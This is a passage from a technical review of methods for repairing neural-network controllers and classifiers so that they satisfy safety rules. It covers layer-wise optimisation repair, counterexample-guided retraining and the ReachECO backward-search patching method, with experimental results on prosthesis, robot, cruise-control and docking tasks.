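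Methods of this kind usually change one layer at a time, because changing several at once would multiply their unknown weights together and make the problem much harder. With one layer, the main difficulty is that later ReLU neurons may switch on or off, so the solver needs a yes-or-no variable for each of these neurons on each sample. Changing the last layer avoids these variables and is much faster, but sometimes no change to that layer can satisfy the rule.

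Majd, Zhou and colleagues (2021), in *Local Repair of Neural Networks Using Optimization*, repaired a network that controlled a simulated robot. The network had learned from an expert that drove to a goal without accounting for an obstacle. They repaired the last layer using 100 reference trajectories, a barrier-function constraint for the obstacle and a constraint for progress towards the goal. In the simulations they show, the repaired robot slowed down near the obstacle and avoided it. The largest weight change was 2.45. When they corrected wrong advice in two small regions of an ACAS Xu network, the changes were about 0.001 or less, perhaps because that network already gave the right advice nearly everywhere else.

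Majd, Clark and colleagues (2023), in *Safe Robot Learning in Assistive Devices through Neural Network Repair*, applied a similar method, NNRepLayer, to a powered ankle prosthesis. They trained a network on a healthy person's walking to predict the ankle angle from sensors on the leg. In separate experiments, they imposed three rules: a limit on the angle, a limit on how much it may change between commands, and a ban on certain combinations of ankle and thigh angles. Each repair used 150 samples, and the test used 2,000 others.

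Majd and colleagues compared NNRepLayer with three alternatives. Fine-tuning continues training on violating samples with corrected labels. Retraining starts from scratch on the original data with those corrections, which makes it the closest of the three to training on cleaned data. REASSURE, an earlier repair method, adds small patches to the network's output. Each cell gives the share of violating test samples that the method fixed, followed by the share of test samples that went from safe to unsafe.

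| Method | Angle limit | Limit on change | Forbidden combinations | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NNRepLayer | 99% / 0.09% | 98% / 0.19% | 93% / 0.11% | 112–480 s |
| Fine-tuning | 97% / 0.95% | 88% / 2.47% | 72% / 0.27% | 8–25 s |
| Retraining | 98% / 0.65% | 98% / 0.28% | 76% / 0.12% | 101–180 s |
| REASSURE | 97% / 0% | 19% / 85% | no solution | 14–30 s |

NNRepLayer guarantees compliance only on the samples used for the repair. On new samples, it left 1% to 7% of the violations in place and introduced a few new ones. Retraining did nearly as well on the two simpler rules but much worse on the forbidden combinations. When the healthy volunteer walked on the prosthesis for ten minutes, the repaired networks stayed within the limits on angle and change. A test on one person is weak evidence that the networks would comply for other users, whose gaits may differ from the samples.

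The optimisation also becomes slow for larger networks. With 256 neurons per layer, Majd and colleagues stopped the solver after ten hours and used the best solution it had found.

### Repeating until no counterexample remains

An engineer can extend the guarantee to every input in a range by alternating between repair and verification. After each repair, a sound verifier checks the network, and the engineer adds any counterexamples to the list of chosen inputs and runs the repair again. If the verifier eventually finds no violation, the network satisfies the rule throughout the range.

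Each repair may leave a violation at a nearby input, and the range contains infinitely many inputs, so the loop of verification and repair may never end. Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023), in *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, prove that the loop ends for linear models and for single ReLU neurons. They also show that it can run forever if the input range is unbounded, or if the verifier returns arbitrary counterexamples instead of the worst ones. They could not determine whether it always ends for ordinary networks with bounded inputs, such as ACAS Xu.

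Using the worst counterexample rather than an arbitrary one mattered less in the experiments. Repairing ACAS Xu networks was faster with verifiers that stopped at the first counterexample than with verifiers that searched for the worst one. Searching for the worst one often reduced the number of rounds, but each round took longer.

The same loop works with retraining. *Automated Synthesis of Certified Neural Networks* (Zavatteri, Bresolin and Navarin, 2024) used it on data that contained violations. The network scores how appropriate eight actions are for a household robot, based on human ratings. When a child is within 0.6 metres, no action may score lower than mopping, and 1.5% of the data break this rule. Mopping near a person must also never score higher than mopping near an animal, and 2.7% of the data break that rule.

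In each round, a solver finds up to 50 counterexamples. The method replaces each wrong output with the closest compliant one, adds similar compliant examples, and trains a new network from scratch. The original violations stay in the data.

Every network eventually passed verification, so a network trained partly on violations can still satisfy a rule for every input. For the rule about children, repair took 16 to 65 rounds and at most two and a half hours, with little effect on the test error. For the rule about people and animals, repair often took fewer than ten rounds. In the worst case, it took 136 rounds and over 14 hours, added more than 118,000 examples to the original 8,840, and the test error rose from 0.060 to 0.161.

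Zavatteri and colleagues enforced the two rules in separate experiments. Santa Cruz, Ferlez and Shoukry (2021) warn in *Safe-by-Repair* that retraining for several rules at once can repeat without ever satisfying them all, because each round may satisfy one rule by breaking another. The proofs also cover only the network's scores. For a rule about where a car or robot ends up, the engineer has to decide which command to change.

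### When the last command is too late

The obvious command to repair is the last one before the violation. Santa Cruz and colleagues repaired such a command in a neural controller for a simulated car. To make the training data unsafe, they took 1,850 examples of safe steering and changed 25 of them, all near a forbidden region, so that the car would steer into it. The trained network steered the car into the region from a state one millimetre outside it.

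The method works on a special type of network in which each linear piece has its own weights. It changes the piece that is active in the bad state, under constraints that keep the car safe for seven steps from a set of starting states that had already passed verification. The repair took less than nine seconds, and the car then stayed out of the forbidden region in a 50-step simulation.

With the published weights, the car turned towards the region at about 0.5 radians per second before the repair and away from it at nearly 10 radians per second afterwards, which is more than one and a half full turns every second. A real car can't turn that fast, so in practice the correction would have to begin earlier.

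The braking car has the same problem. Suppose it starts 15 metres from the wall at 10 m/s, and the network sends a command every 0.2 seconds but never brakes. The car moves 2 metres closer between commands, so the last command before the crash comes 1 metre from the wall. The table shows what happens if full braking at 5 m/s² starts at that command or an earlier one.

| Gap when full braking starts | Result |
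|---|---|
| 1 m | Hits the wall at 9.5 m/s |
| 3 m | Hits the wall at 8.4 m/s |
| 5 m | Hits the wall at 7.1 m/s |
| 7 m | Hits the wall at 5.5 m/s |
| 9 m | Hits the wall at 3.2 m/s |
| 11 m | Stops 1 m from the wall |

The repair has to change the command at 11 metres or earlier, at least five commands before the last one. An engineer who knows the control invariant set d ≥ v²/10 can easily find the command at 11 metres, because it takes the car out of the set. For many systems, nobody has computed such a set.

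### Searching backwards for an earlier choice

ReachECO, a method by Kresse and colleagues, finds the command to change without needing the invariant set in advance. It works on controllers that divide the state space into cells and give one command per cell. The experiments use networks that run as digital logic circuits and have this property. The method combines reachability analysis with a backward search:

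1. Calculate boxes that contain every state the closed loop can reach, one step at a time.
2. If the command for a box could cause a violation, look for another command that is safe for one step.
3. If there is none, go back one step and look for a series of commands that is safe for one step longer. Repeat until the search succeeds or reaches the start.
4. Choose commands for the affected cells that satisfy all the repairs found so far, and resume the calculation from the earliest step that the change affects.

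For the car, the calculation first fails at 1 metre. The backward search rejects braking from 3 and 5 metres but accepts it from 7 metres, because the car then stays clear of the wall for the four commands that the search checks. When the forward calculation resumes, it finds a crash during the fifth command. The search goes back further and accepts braking from 9 metres, but this only delays the crash until the seventh command. The search then reaches 11 metres, and braking from there stops the car in time.

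ReachECO can shorten this process by recording "losing" states, from which no available command prevents a violation, and treating entry into any of them as a failure. If the engineer supplies the complete set of losing states, the search never has to go more than one step ahead.

Repairs can also conflict. For example, two runs might pass through the same cell, with one repair needing hard braking there and the other gentle braking. ReachECO keeps all the safe alternatives it has found and gives them to a constraint solver, which searches for one command per cell that satisfies every repair, giving priority to commands close to the originals. If no combination works, the search goes back another step for the conflicting repairs.

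The final patch is a small table of corrections. When the state falls in a repaired cell, the circuit adds the stored correction to the network's command. Otherwise, it adds zero. The patch resembles a safety filter computed in advance, so the controller needs no safety calculations while it runs.

### What ReachECO guarantees

If ReachECO returns a controller, no run from the starting set breaks the rule during the steps that ReachECO examined. The guarantee has no time limit if the calculated boxes stop growing, because they then form a set that the closed loop can't leave. The guarantee assumes that the boxes contain every state the real system can reach, so it depends on the model of the system.

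Kresse and colleagues also prove that the procedure always ends, which counterexample-guided retraining does not guarantee. The proof requires finitely many cells, commands and steps, and a solver that finds a compatible set of repairs whenever one exists. The procedure may still end with the answer "unknown".

The completeness result guarantees that ReachECO returns a certified controller if the search tries every command and some controller with the same cells would pass ReachECO's own safety check. A safe controller can still fail the check, because the boxes are usually larger than the true reachable sets. Trying every command is usually too slow, and the experiments used short lists of commands instead. The guarantee then holds only if the list includes the commands that a passing controller needs.

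### Cruise control, docking and a car

In the cruise-control task, five controllers trained by reinforcement learning collided in 12% to 33% of test runs. ReachECO repaired all five and proved them safe for unlimited time. Their average reward rose from 2,434 to 3,861, probably because each collision carried a large penalty. The proof assumes that the car ahead keeps a constant speed and that the following car can brake at 100 m/s², about ten times gravitational acceleration.

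Repair was much faster when ReachECO had a record of the losing states. With starting gaps of up to 30 metres, repair took 163 seconds on average when ReachECO recorded no losing states, 29 seconds when it recorded them along the way, and 3 seconds when it had the exact set from the start.

In the 2025 competition for closed-loop verification tools, no entry could certify the spacecraft docking task for the full set of starting states. Kresse and colleagues certified all three of their own controllers from a larger starting set until the spacecraft had docked, which took more than 850 steps. One controller passed without changes. Another had been safe in every test run but needed changes in five cells to pass. The third had broken the speed limit in about 24% of test runs from the starting set, and ReachECO changed 3,309 of its cells, less than 0.001% of the total. The repairs took between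 15 and 65 minutes.

For a car steering between obstacles, 1,000 test runs showed no violations, but the reachability calculation found a possible one after three steps. ReachECO changed 39 cells in 42 seconds, and the controller then passed verification. The test runs almost never reached some of these cells. The original commands there might have caused rare crashes, or the boxes might have been too large.

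### Patching compared with retraining

Kresse and colleagues compared ReachECO with other repair methods on cruise control, with starting gaps of up to 100 metres. The commands range from −1 to 1, and the last column gives the average change over all states. The ordinary networks began with fewer collisions than most of the circuit controllers, so the two types can be compared only approximately.

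| Method | Given the losing states | Certified | Time | Commands changed | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReachECO | Yes | Yes | 2 s | 8% | 0.036 |
| Retraining on failures, circuit controller | Yes | Yes | 25 s | 97% | 0.324 |
| Retraining on failures, ordinary network | Yes | Yes | 1,760 s | 48% | 0.036 |
| REASSURE patches, ordinary network | Yes | Not checked | 88 s | 1% | 0.003 |
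| ReachECO, trying only full braking | No | Yes | 19 s | 13% | 0.057 |
| More reinforcement learning, ordinary network | No | No | 47 s | 41% | 0.151 |

Both methods of retraining on failures produced a certified controller, so retraining can work if a verifier checks every round and the engineer knows the correct command for each failure. But retraining also changed commands across much of the state space, including many that were already safe. The certificate rules out new collisions, but it doesn't show that the car still drives smoothly or efficiently. The verifier couldn't check the network repaired with REASSURE because it doesn't support the kind of patch REASSURE adds. Further reinforcement learning without the losing states was unstable and never eliminated collisions in tests.

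A patch leaves the commands in all other cells unchanged, but it can change which states the system visits later. A car that brakes earlier, for example, may reach states where the original network behaves badly. ReachECO therefore repeats the forward calculation after every repair.

None of these experiments compares repair with training on cleaned data for the same closed-loop task. The racing study showed that cleaning alone gives no guarantee, but it may be a useful first step. In the docking task, the controller that was unsafe in tests needed hundreds of times as many changes as either of the others, which suggests that a safer starting controller can need less repair.

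ReachECO's three tasks have only two to four state variables, and Kresse and colleagues name larger systems as the main challenge. The household robot's network had 28 inputs, but its rules did not require a model of how the robot moves. For larger closed-loop systems, *Counterexample-Guided Repair of Reinforcement Learning Systems Using Safety Critics* (2024) replaces the computationally intensive safety calculation with a second network, called a safety critic, that estimates whether a command is safe. The critic can also be wrong, so the method repairs both networks together. If the critic rates a newly found failure as safe, the method must correct the critic before it can continue repairing the controller.
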